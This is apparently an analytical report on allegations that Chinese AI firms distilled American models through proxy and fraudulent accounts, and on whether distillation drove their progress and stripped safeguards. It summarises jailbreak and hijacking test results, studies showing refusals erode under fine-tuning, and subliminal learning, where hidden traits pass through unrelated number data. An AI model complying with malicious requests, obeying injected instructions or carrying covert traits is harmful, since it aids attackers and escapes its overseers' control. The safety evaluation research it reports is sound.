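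The most specific allegation is that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread sessions evenly among them. This would keep any one account from reaching its usage limit, which would be as useful to programmers sharing subscriptions as to a distillation pipeline.

StepFun's announcement of its new flagship, *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026), shows that the company knows how to automate a process much like distillation. StepFun gave the model 24 hours to improve a smaller Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME. Step 5 Preview could send training data through an API to an "annotator", a labelling service. It decided how to use the service, changed the training data, and adjusted its approach after each test. The Qwen model's score rose from 53.3% to 60%, or from 16 to 18 of the 30 problems. Claude Opus 5 raised the Qwen model to the same score but used more of the annotator's tokens. StepFun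 doesn't say which model did the annotating, so the experiment isn't evidence that StepFun trained on the outputs of American models.

The same announcement describes another test, which shows why a developer might send Claude many requests for legitimate research. Step 5 Preview spent about 22 hours optimising a program for an Nvidia chip, and StepFun compared the result with one from Claude Opus 5. A few dozen such comparisons would produce a lot of traffic, though probably not millions of exchanges.

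### Z.AI and the GLM models

Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its own models' reasoning.

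Anthropic gives much more detail about the Claude part. It says Z.AI captured Claude's written-out reasoning, then sent the transcripts back through Claude to clean them up for training. Anthropic counted more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June, most of them for cleaning, including 770,609 in one cleaning step. Z.AI allegedly rotated the extraction traffic through 273 fraudulent accounts. If those accounts carried all 3 million exchanges, each averaged about 1,100 a day, far more than the roughly six a day implied by Anthropic's figures for Moonshot's accounts.

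The purpose of these requests is clearer than that of MiniMax's. Companies have many reasons to ask coding assistants to repair programs, but it is hard to think of an ordinary reason to clean hundreds of thousands of transcripts of another model's reasoning. The cleaning strongly suggests that Z.AI was preparing training data, though it doesn't show that the data was used to train a finished model.

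It also gives a better idea of how much usable material Z.AI obtained. If each transcript went through that cleaning step once, there were about 770,000 transcripts, close to the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. At the average length of DeepSeek's examples, they would contain about 4.1 billion tokens. This is consistent with the agencies' "billions of tokens", although the agencies may have relied on Anthropic's data. The figure of 3 million exchanges probably counts the same transcripts several times, because Claude extracted, cleaned and checked them in separate steps.

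Anthropic also attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges to Z.AI over 17 days in June and July. If those 17 days include the ten days in June, traffic fell by about four-fifths in the other seven, to fewer than 60,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic doesn't say whether its countermeasures caused the fall.

The traffic Anthropic counted came too late to train GLM-5.2, but Z.AI could have used it for the next model, GLM-5.3. A continuous 17-day period that reaches into July can't start before 15 June, and Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. According to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, a DeepLearning.AI news report, GLM-5.3 has the same 743-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training after pretraining. Cleaned reasoning transcripts would be most useful at that stage.

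GLM-5.3's score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Z.AI also reports a larger gain in cybersecurity than it expected. It had added training data about finding software vulnerabilities and expected the model to get somewhat better at finding single bugs. As training continued, the model began to plan multi-step attacks, and it eventually scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

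Anthropic's account of the months before GLM-5.3 fits this description. It alleges that Z.AI's researchers turned public vulnerability data into hacking exercises and collected solutions from the top model of another American company, which it doesn't name. They allegedly used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions. Both sides therefore agree that Z.AI trained for cybersecurity with vulnerability data, but they differ on how much credit American models deserve. Software can check the answers to many such exercises, so Z.AI could have made much of the progress with RL alone.

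Anthropic says that Z.AI, besides extracting Claude's reasoning, used Claude to judge its own models' answers, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Anthropic could see these requests but apparently not Z.AI's training runs, so it says only that Z.AI "likely" used the results throughout its training process.

The agencies' claim about GPT-5.5 has much less public evidence behind it. OpenAI has not published a count of Z.AI's requests to its models, and Anthropic can't see those requests. The unnamed model in the hacking exercises may have been one of OpenAI's, but that campaign was about cybersecurity, while the agencies describe a general effort to develop reasoning.

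### How much outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the case against Z.AI most thoroughly, because Anthropic has named a teacher model, a month and a likely student model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are also unusually good to compare because they share a base model, so any Claude-written web pages in their pretraining data affected both equally. If GLM-5.3 reasons much more like Claude Opus 4.8 than GLM-5.2 does, Z.AI must have introduced the extra resemblance in later training. Z.AI could still have got Claude's text from a public dataset, but researchers could test that explanation by comparing the resemblance with what training on those datasets would produce. They would need nothing from Anthropic or Z.AI except access to the two models.

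MiniMax comes second. The company has acknowledged using stronger teachers, and anyone can download M2. But Anthropic hasn't named the Claude or MiniMax models involved, so a real test would need its cooperation. Anthropic could publish a sample of the replies it sent to MiniMax's alleged accounts, along with similar Claude replies it never sent to anyone. Researchers could then measure the probability each MiniMax model assigns to the two sets. A model trained on the delivered replies should assign them a higher probability, while one that only picked up Claude's style from the web should assign both sets about the same probability. The difference for a single reply would be tiny, but it could be clear over many thousands.

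The public evidence against StepFun is much weaker than the evidence against MiniMax and Z.AI. Outsiders can confirm that the nine models it allegedly distilled existed at the right time, but they have no traffic figures or sample prompts, and apparently no Step 4 model to test.

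## How much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six firms' model development. If they are right, the firms' models would have been much weaker, or come out much later, without outputs from American models. The public evidence doesn't establish this. It better supports the view that distillation probably saved the firms some months on particular skills, especially coding and agentic work, while pretraining, computing power and reinforcement learning produced most of their models' abilities.

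The answer also depends on what the firms would have used instead. A company that lost access to Claude could use its own models as teachers, download a competitor's model, or pay people to write examples. The fair comparison is with a model trained on the best available substitute. The agencies' milder claim, that companies which distil "see significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less, could well be true even if the larger claim is false.

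### Do the biggest copiers have the best models?

If distillation were the main source of the models' ability, the firms that took the most would tend to have the best models. By Anthropic's counts, Alibaba took by far the most and Z.AI the least of the five firms with published figures. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and helped build the open Olmo models, and Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect ranked the Chinese developers in their July 2026 podcast, *Open models recap*. They put Moonshot and Z.AI at the top and Alibaba and DeepSeek a step below. Z.AI earned its place largely with GLM-5.2, which it released before most of the traffic that Anthropic counted.

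This comparison is crude because Anthropic sees only requests to Claude, its counts cover different periods, and the firms have different amounts of money and chips. Still, the ranking shows no sign that the number of requests determines a model's quality.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in February 2026, Lambert estimated the volume at 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is much higher than most estimates, and Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set had only 20 billion tokens. Lambert thought 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but still wouldn't call the data a crucial factor, partly because it is hard to use well.

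### How far behind the Chinese models are

Several groups have estimated the lag. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and in October 2026 it published a separate estimate for cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's estimate for its own V4 model.

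| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek, spring 2026 | V4 and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

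These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the lag shrank from seven months to three. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of benchmarks for models from different years, because every benchmark is tied to a particular period. Brand complains that each side picks the tests that suit it. In his own programming work, he found Kimi K3 roughly level with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, when the newest version was GPT-5.6.

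One would expect a short lag from either distillation or ordinary competition, so it is more informative to look at when the gap narrowed. SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, tracks the gap on Epoch's index in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5.

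Most of the catching up therefore took place before late 2024, when the agencies say the first campaign properly began. The gap then widened during 2025, when they say five of the six firms were distilling. This timing counts against the view that copying drove the convergence, but doesn't rule it out. Firms could have copied GPT-4 in 2023 without anyone noticing, and data collected in late 2025 would mostly have improved models released in 2026. American companies also made rapid progress in 2025, so the gap might have been wider still without distillation. SCSP itself cautions that "Convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmarks alone can't separate the firms' own progress from the gains of copying.

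The gap widens when an American company launches a model and narrows when the next open one arrives, so that it "resets every release cycle", as Mozilla puts it. Any competent follower would produce this pattern, even without distillation. One explanation, from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), is that a breakthrough shows other developers what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information.

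If Chinese models' ability came from distillation rather than imitation of ideas, they should lag most in the skills that American companies refuse to sell. Their longer lag in cybersecurity, where American providers restrict their models heavily, fits this quite well. It isn't conclusive, because cybersecurity also requires long, difficult tasks, on which weaker models tend to fall further behind. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is an exception, since it scored above Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on one cybersecurity benchmark.

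Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 177 days behind, which is 84 days further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Amazon respected its competitors' terms and Moonshot didn't, distillation could explain some of those 84 days, but so could Moonshot's greater experience with open models.

Amazon's position also supports a point that Lambert and Brand make against the agencies. Anyone can download GLM or Kimi models and train on their answers, including the full reasoning, without using proxies. If that were enough to catch up, everyone would have caught up with those models already, but American companies that have tried have found it hard. This is good evidence that distillation isn't sufficient, although it could still be necessary for a firm with few chips.

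### Looking for traces of a teacher

A student model picks up some of its teacher's habits, such as words it uses often and ways of opening a reply. Researchers usually look for these with a classifier, a small model trained on thousands of answers from known models to recognise which model wrote a text. They then run it on answers from the suspected model. If the classifier attributes many of these to Claude, the suspected model's writing resembles Claude's.

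In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek, and it was right 97.1% of the time. The differences largely remained when another model rewrote or translated the text. DeepSeek's writing was therefore distinguishable from ChatGPT's, but a classifier trained to separate two models can do so even when they are quite similar.

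Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, used the method on R1 in March 2025 and reported that 74.2% of R1's answers matched OpenAI's style. Many people took this as proof of distillation, but the result is hard to trust because the same test missed a known case of distillation. Copyleaks found almost no resemblance between Microsoft's Phi-4 and any known model, and interpreted this as a sign of independent training, although Microsoft had openly trained Phi-4 on large amounts of synthetic data and named GPT-4 as its teacher.

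*Who Taught You That?* (2025), by Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, tested the approach on student models with known teachers. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues, but grammatical patterns, such as a preferred order of nouns, verbs and adjectives, worked better. The researchers had to identify each student's teacher from a fixed list, and the students were trained on one task. A commercial model may have learned from its own predecessors, several competitors, public datasets and the web, so finding its teachers is much harder.

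Provenance tests address a narrower question, whether a developer made one model by modifying the weights of another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), gave two models the same prompts, counted how often they produced the same next token, and compared that rate with the rate for unrelated models. Between 90% and 95% of the matches they reported were correct. The test is convincing because of this comparison, which is very hard to repeat for distillation. Almost every recent model's training data includes text written by ChatGPT and Claude, so few unrelated models are left.

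*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, tried to measure distillation more directly. The researchers compared models' answers with GPT-4o's and used trick prompts to get models to contradict themselves about who had made them. Most well-known models except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao showed signs of heavy distillation. Base models showed more signs of distillation than fine-tuned models.

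The result for base models weakens the popular argument that a Chinese model must have copied Claude because it says "I am Claude". Brand gives the best version of this argument. A model acquires its manners and personality in supervised fine-tuning, so a wrong name suggests that the fine-tuning data included another model's answers. But a base model hasn't been fine-tuned. If it is even more confused about its identity, much of the confusion must come from pretraining, which supports the web-text explanation for why V3 called itself ChatGPT.

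Google had the same problem in December 2023, when its Gemini Pro model sometimes identified itself as Baidu's Ernie to users who asked in Chinese. Hardly anyone concluded that Google had built Gemini by distilling Ernie. Kimi and DeepSeek customers who got the answer "I am Claude" in July 2026 may actually have been using Claude, if the two firms were forwarding requests to it as Anthropic alleges. A model that always gives its own name could still have learned from Claude, because a developer can easily delete or replace Claude's name in the training data.

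Resemblance is also weak evidence of ability, as the Berkeley team's copies of ChatGPT showed in 2023. A student model trained on tasks written by Claude might become much more capable without sounding anything like Claude.

### What another model's answers can't supply

Nobody can copy a neural network's design from its replies. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with two important inventions, multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt at a problem against the average of a group of attempts. DeepSeek published both in the first half of 2024, before the earliest campaign in the agencies' document. mtslive's *America First* says that American laboratories have adopted Chinese techniques too, but that Kimi K3 is certainly "borrowing something from US models".

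Chips matter at least as much as distillation. Uren reports that DeepSeek's V4 was long delayed because the company failed to train it on Huawei's processors and went back to Nvidia's. If DeepSeek had relied mainly on the outputs of American models, a chip shortage should have hurt it less. Lambert and Brand think the Chinese firms' chip supply grew sharply in late 2025 and early 2026 through smuggling, rented machines in countries such as Malaysia, and more domestic production. The firms also have fewer customers than OpenAI, which leaves more of their chips for training.

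Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. This also suggests that they did not mostly copy, since a company that did would have less need for experiments. However, some of the experiments are probably tests of how best to use copied data.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American developers have also chosen to build on Chinese models. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Cursor could have bought answers from any American company, but it wanted a large pretrained model, which would have cost far more to make. Its choice shows that Kimi K2.5 had value that a collection of answers couldn't provide,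 though the model may still have been trained on some distilled data.

### The dispute over distillation's share

The agencies would have a stronger argument in the firms' persistence than in the scale of the campaigns. The firms allegedly rebuilt their access after every ban, even after public accusations, which suggests that they had no equally good substitute. But the data was also cheap, even for Alibaba, and that alone could explain why they kept going.

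Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. This evidence doesn't depend on the American companies' logs, and it makes it very hard to argue that the practice is rare. But the documents can't show how much worse the resulting models would have been without distillation.

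Anthropic makes a weaker claim than the agencies. In a paper on competition with China, it says that Chinese laboratories have "world-class talent" and that a lack of computing power holds them back. It says they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models, but doesn't say which matters more. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, quotes the cybersecurity executive Dmitri Alperovitch calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. It also concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

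tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, treat distillation as one of several American contributions, along with smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and researchers returning from the United States. They call its influence "plausibly significant" and give it special attention partly because it seems fixable. The word "core" might be easier to defend for all of these contributions together than for distillation alone.

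Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as training shifts to reinforcement learning. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has argued the opposite, that American models are especially valuable for grading a student model's attempts. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so using a model like Fable 5 to grade them would be far too slow and "insanely expensive".

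The cost may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. If a firm had Claude Opus grade 30 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, and each reply was 500 tokens long, it would pay about $3.4 million at list prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. But 30 million requests are more than Anthropic attributed to Moonshot over three months, and waiting for the replies would leave expensive chips idle. A firm could more easily train its own grader on a sample of Claude's grades, and Claude would still have contributed something to the firm's model.

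*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, focuses on substitutes for distillation. American companies pay businesses such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for worked solutions by human experts. Chinese companies get similar material from American models because that is cheaper and easier, but China has plenty of experts they could pay instead. A firm could also have its own model attempt each problem many times and train on the correct solutions, though this wastes some computing power. The essay argues that the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on, and that worked examples are needed only to get started.

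This argument is persuasive about the long run but less so about timing, because hiring thousands of experts takes a while and the firms are already short of computing power. Anthropic also alleges that some of the firms used Claude to write the tasks, which the essay identifies as the real bottleneck. Both sceptics have an interest in the dispute. Lambert opposes any restriction on distillation, and Zyphra itself trains on other companies' models. The companies on the other side are trying to protect their products.

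Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that American industry is divided. In July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. It called distillation essential and asked politicians not to confuse it with unauthorised collection. Meta then released the model Muse Glimmer and emphasised that it had used distillation throughout training. If distillation is essential to Meta, it is harder to believe that Moonshot gains little from it.

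In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Kyle Chan calls distillation an important problem but says the Chinese laboratories also have "a fundamental capability" of their own.

### What the saving might be worth in months

Epoch AI published the most careful estimate in April 2026. Leading American companies have roughly ten times as much computing power as the smaller Chinese ones, and Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a firm reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power. This narrows the gap without closing it. Epoch's evidence includes the small models distilled from R1, and Olmo 3, which matched the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, partly through distillation.

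A saving in computing can be expressed as months of progress. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result almost threefold a year. Together, these trends make a model's effective computing grow about 12.6-fold a year. A technique that cuts the computing needed by a factor *s* is therefore equivalent to 12 × ln(*s*) / ln(12.6) months of progress.

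| Computing needed falls by a factor of | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 5.2 months |
| 5 | 7.6 months |

None of these savings is small compared with a lag of three or four months. With a threefold saving, a firm now three months behind would have been about eight months behind without distillation, and the agencies could reasonably call that critical. But the growth rates are two years old, and Epoch's evidence comes mostly from small student models whose developers had full access to the teacher. Distilling Claude into a huge model through unreliable proxies probably saves much less, except in a few skills. Lambert guesses that Chinese firms gain "a few months on a specific domain". He and the agencies therefore disagree partly about how many domains benefit.

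### Training with and without the data

One experiment could settle much of this. A firm would make three copies of a single pretrained model. It would fine-tune the first on all its usual data, the second on the same data with every answer from an American model replaced by one from the best Chinese model available, and the third on the same data with the American answers removed. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning and take tests written afterwards, so that none could have seen the questions. The difference between the first and third copies' scores would show the most that the American answers could be worth.

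The firm could then keep training the second copy until it caught up with the first. If that took a week, the American data would have saved the firm only a little time. If it took another six months, or the second copy never caught up, the agencies would be right. The firm would need to repeat the comparison several times, because two models trained on identical data can score a few points apart.

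Brand says the result of a similar comparison is an open question and doesn't expect a paper to answer it, because the firm would have to reveal what it had taken and how. But Anthropic could run a version of the comparison, since Moonshot and DeepSeek have published the pretrained bases of Kimi K2 and V3, and Anthropic knows what kinds of prompts it attributes to each firm. It could have Claude and an open Chinese model answer similar prompts, train one copy of Kimi K2's base on each set of answers, and publish how the two copies' abilities differ. This would leave out whatever the firms took from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic would have to guess at Moonshot's training methods, but it would measure distillation's contribution more directly than any count of exchanges.

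## Whether safeguards transfer along with abilities

American companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", so dangerous abilities would spread without the protections. Michael Kratsios went further in an April White House memorandum, which Digital Policy Alert identifies as NSTM-4. According to ASIS International, he wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models".

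Anthropic describes missing safeguards as a side effect of copying, one that would occur even if the developer wanted a safe model. Kratsios instead describes a decision by the developer, and a developer who wants a permissive model can make one without copying anyone.

### Why refusals rarely reach the student

A student model can learn refusals like any other text if its training data contains enough examples. But the campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, where the teacher model seldom has reason to refuse. The copier then discards most refusals because they don't solve the problem. Suppose Claude refused one request in 1,000 over a million exchanges, and the copier's software caught 95% of the refusals. The student would be trained on the remaining 50, about one in every 20,000 examples. Anyone collecting worked solutions would filter out refusals,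 so the filtering doesn't show that the copier wanted to remove safeguards.

Some protections don't appear in a model's replies. Providers run classifiers, separate programs on their servers that read the traffic and block dangerous requests. A copier who triggers one gets an error message or, with Fable 5, an answer from a weaker model, and can't tell from either how the classifier flagged the request. Providers also train some models to reason about safety rules in their chain of thought before they answer, a method called deliberative alignment. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes its use in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When a provider hides the chain of thought, the copier sees the refusal but not the reasons for it.

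The word "retain" is a little misleading, because a firm that starts from its own pretrained model has few refusals to lose and must add them itself. A developer that starts from a finished assistant, as DeepSeek did when it taught Llama to reason, can weaken refusals that another company added. Most of the published experiments measure this weakening, although the accused firms built their flagship models on their own pretrained bases.

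### What the government tests found

In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. It used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to keep a model from refusing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

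According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so the results leave out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through their providers, which may have given them extra protection. Gpt-oss is a fairer comparison because anyone can download it too. If the 8% includes gpt-oss, training alone can make a model quite resistant to that jailbreak.

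Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. It refused most of CAISI's 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused in ten tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, though far more often than the American ones. CAISI left the American providers' server-side safeguards on and added none to the Chinese models, so the gap with the American models in biology doesn't show how much the models themselves differ.

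Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more ability in cybersecurity and apparently little to restrain it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that had no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American models in the assessment ran with their server-side safeguards switched off, so the results compare the models' hacking ability but not their willingness to refuse.

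These results support Anthropic's concern about capable models with weak protections, but they don't show that distillation is the cause. DeepSeek and Z.AI are both accused of distillation, yet CAISI found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese models it tested. The traffic that Anthropic attributes to Z.AI also came too late to have shaped GLM-5.2.

### Refusals before and after distillation

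*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. It also tested V3 and R1. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely, mostly as judged by GPT-4o.

| Test | Llama 3.3 | Llama taught by R1 | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad safety policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
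| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code-running tool | 70.4 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Llama became less safe on all four tests, with by far the largest drop on the code-running tool. But R1 also scored 33 points below V3 on that test, and DeepSeek says R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, not from another company's model. Training a model to reason may therefore weaken its refusals with or without a teacher. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 95.4% on the same test, so this training doesn't have to leave a model unsafe.

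R1 was also a fairly permissive teacher. Its Llama student scored close to it on three of the four tests, so the result is weak evidence about what a student would learn from a stricter model such as Claude.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained three small assistants on harmless instructions. One copy of each learned only from the dataset's reference answers, and another also learned from a larger model of the same family. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each copy complied with on two safety tests, so lower is better.

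| Student | Safety test | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

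Distillation weakened refusals in every case, but so did ordinary fine-tuning, usually by about as much. Llama's HarmBench score is the main exception. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from further training on examples that contain no refusals, whoever wrote them. Budathoki and colleagues also found that when they removed the chat-formatting markers from the examples, distillation raised Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench by 3 points instead of 35. These students learned from their teachers' probabilities, so the figures may not apply exactly to query-based distillation.

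Other comparisons gave mixed results. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that one kind of attack succeeded against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 7.9% of the time before the model was trained on R1's examples and 58.6% afterwards. Two Qwen models, however, became more resistant. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, apparently learned some caution from R1's reasoning. It was only a base model before that training, so it is closer than Llama to the accused firms' starting point.

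*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six pairs of models, before and after distillation, on risky questions in Chinese. The distilled models generally refused less often, but most gave fewer harmful answers. The highest harm rate fell from 17.77% to 7.61%, although two Qwen models got worse. A model can engage with a risky question and still answer responsibly, so a study that counts only refusals may overstate the danger.

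### Distillation or the developer's choices

Developers can add safeguards after distillation or include them in the training data. DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety grader built from 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no documented safety training for the smaller models that learned from R1. DeepSeek evidently knew how to do safety training and seems to have omitted it for the smaller models.

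Adding safety training to a distilled model can make it refuse too many harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Both handled harmful requests better, but the share of harmless requests they refused rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other, which few customers would accept.

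Students can also be trained to copy a teacher's safety reasoning, but the results are uneven. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the student's safety depended on its teacher, and that larger or more capable teachers weren't always better. According to *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), some students kept giving harmful answers even after training on safe responses. The reasoning behind the safe responses sometimes wavered over whether to help, or revealed dangerous details before refusing, and the students learned from that too.

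DeepSeek's handling of politics also suggests that developers train into their models the behaviour they care about. Anthropic alleges that the company collected politically inoffensive answers from Claude, and NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

An experiment could separate the effect of distillation from the developer's choices. A laboratory would make four copies of one pretrained model. It would train two on an American model's answers to coding and maths problems, and two on its own model's answers to the same problems. It would give one copy from each pair the same safety training, and then test all four on the same harmful requests without outside filters.

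If the copies taught by the American model complied more often, both with and without safety training, distillation itself would be to blame. If copies complied equally often whichever model taught them, but much less often after safety training, developers who skipped that training would be to blame. The results from Budathoki and colleagues make the second outcome more likely. The copies taught by the American model might even be slightly safer, because some of Claude's ordinary answers are cautious.

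Kratsios's claim that safeguards were deliberately stripped needs a different kind of evidence, such as internal instructions to remove safety examples that the firm could have kept. Neither the memorandum's summaries nor CAISI's tests provide such evidence.

The dispute has limited practical importance for open-weight models. CAISI points out that anyone running such a model on their own machines can remove its refusals. Even if Moonshot had copied Claude's refusals perfectly, they would have offered little protection against a determined user once the weights were public. Distillation therefore adds to the danger mainly by transferring abilities.

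### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, the student has learned only what the text shows. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a strange exception called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original experiments worked with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a Qwen model. Claude's caution might conceivably pass to a student through computer code in the same way.

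This kind of transfer is probably limited between competitors' models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) trained student models on numbers from a teacher model that had been told to love cats, and measured how often the students expressed that preference.

| Teacher | Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | The same model | 2.0% | 67.7% |
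| Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | OLMo, 7 billion | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The preference passed only when teacher and student were the same model. Even a different size of Qwen didn't pick it up.

Blank and colleagues explain this through the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt:

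v = average of [h(prompt with "you love cats") − h(prompt with a neutral instruction)]

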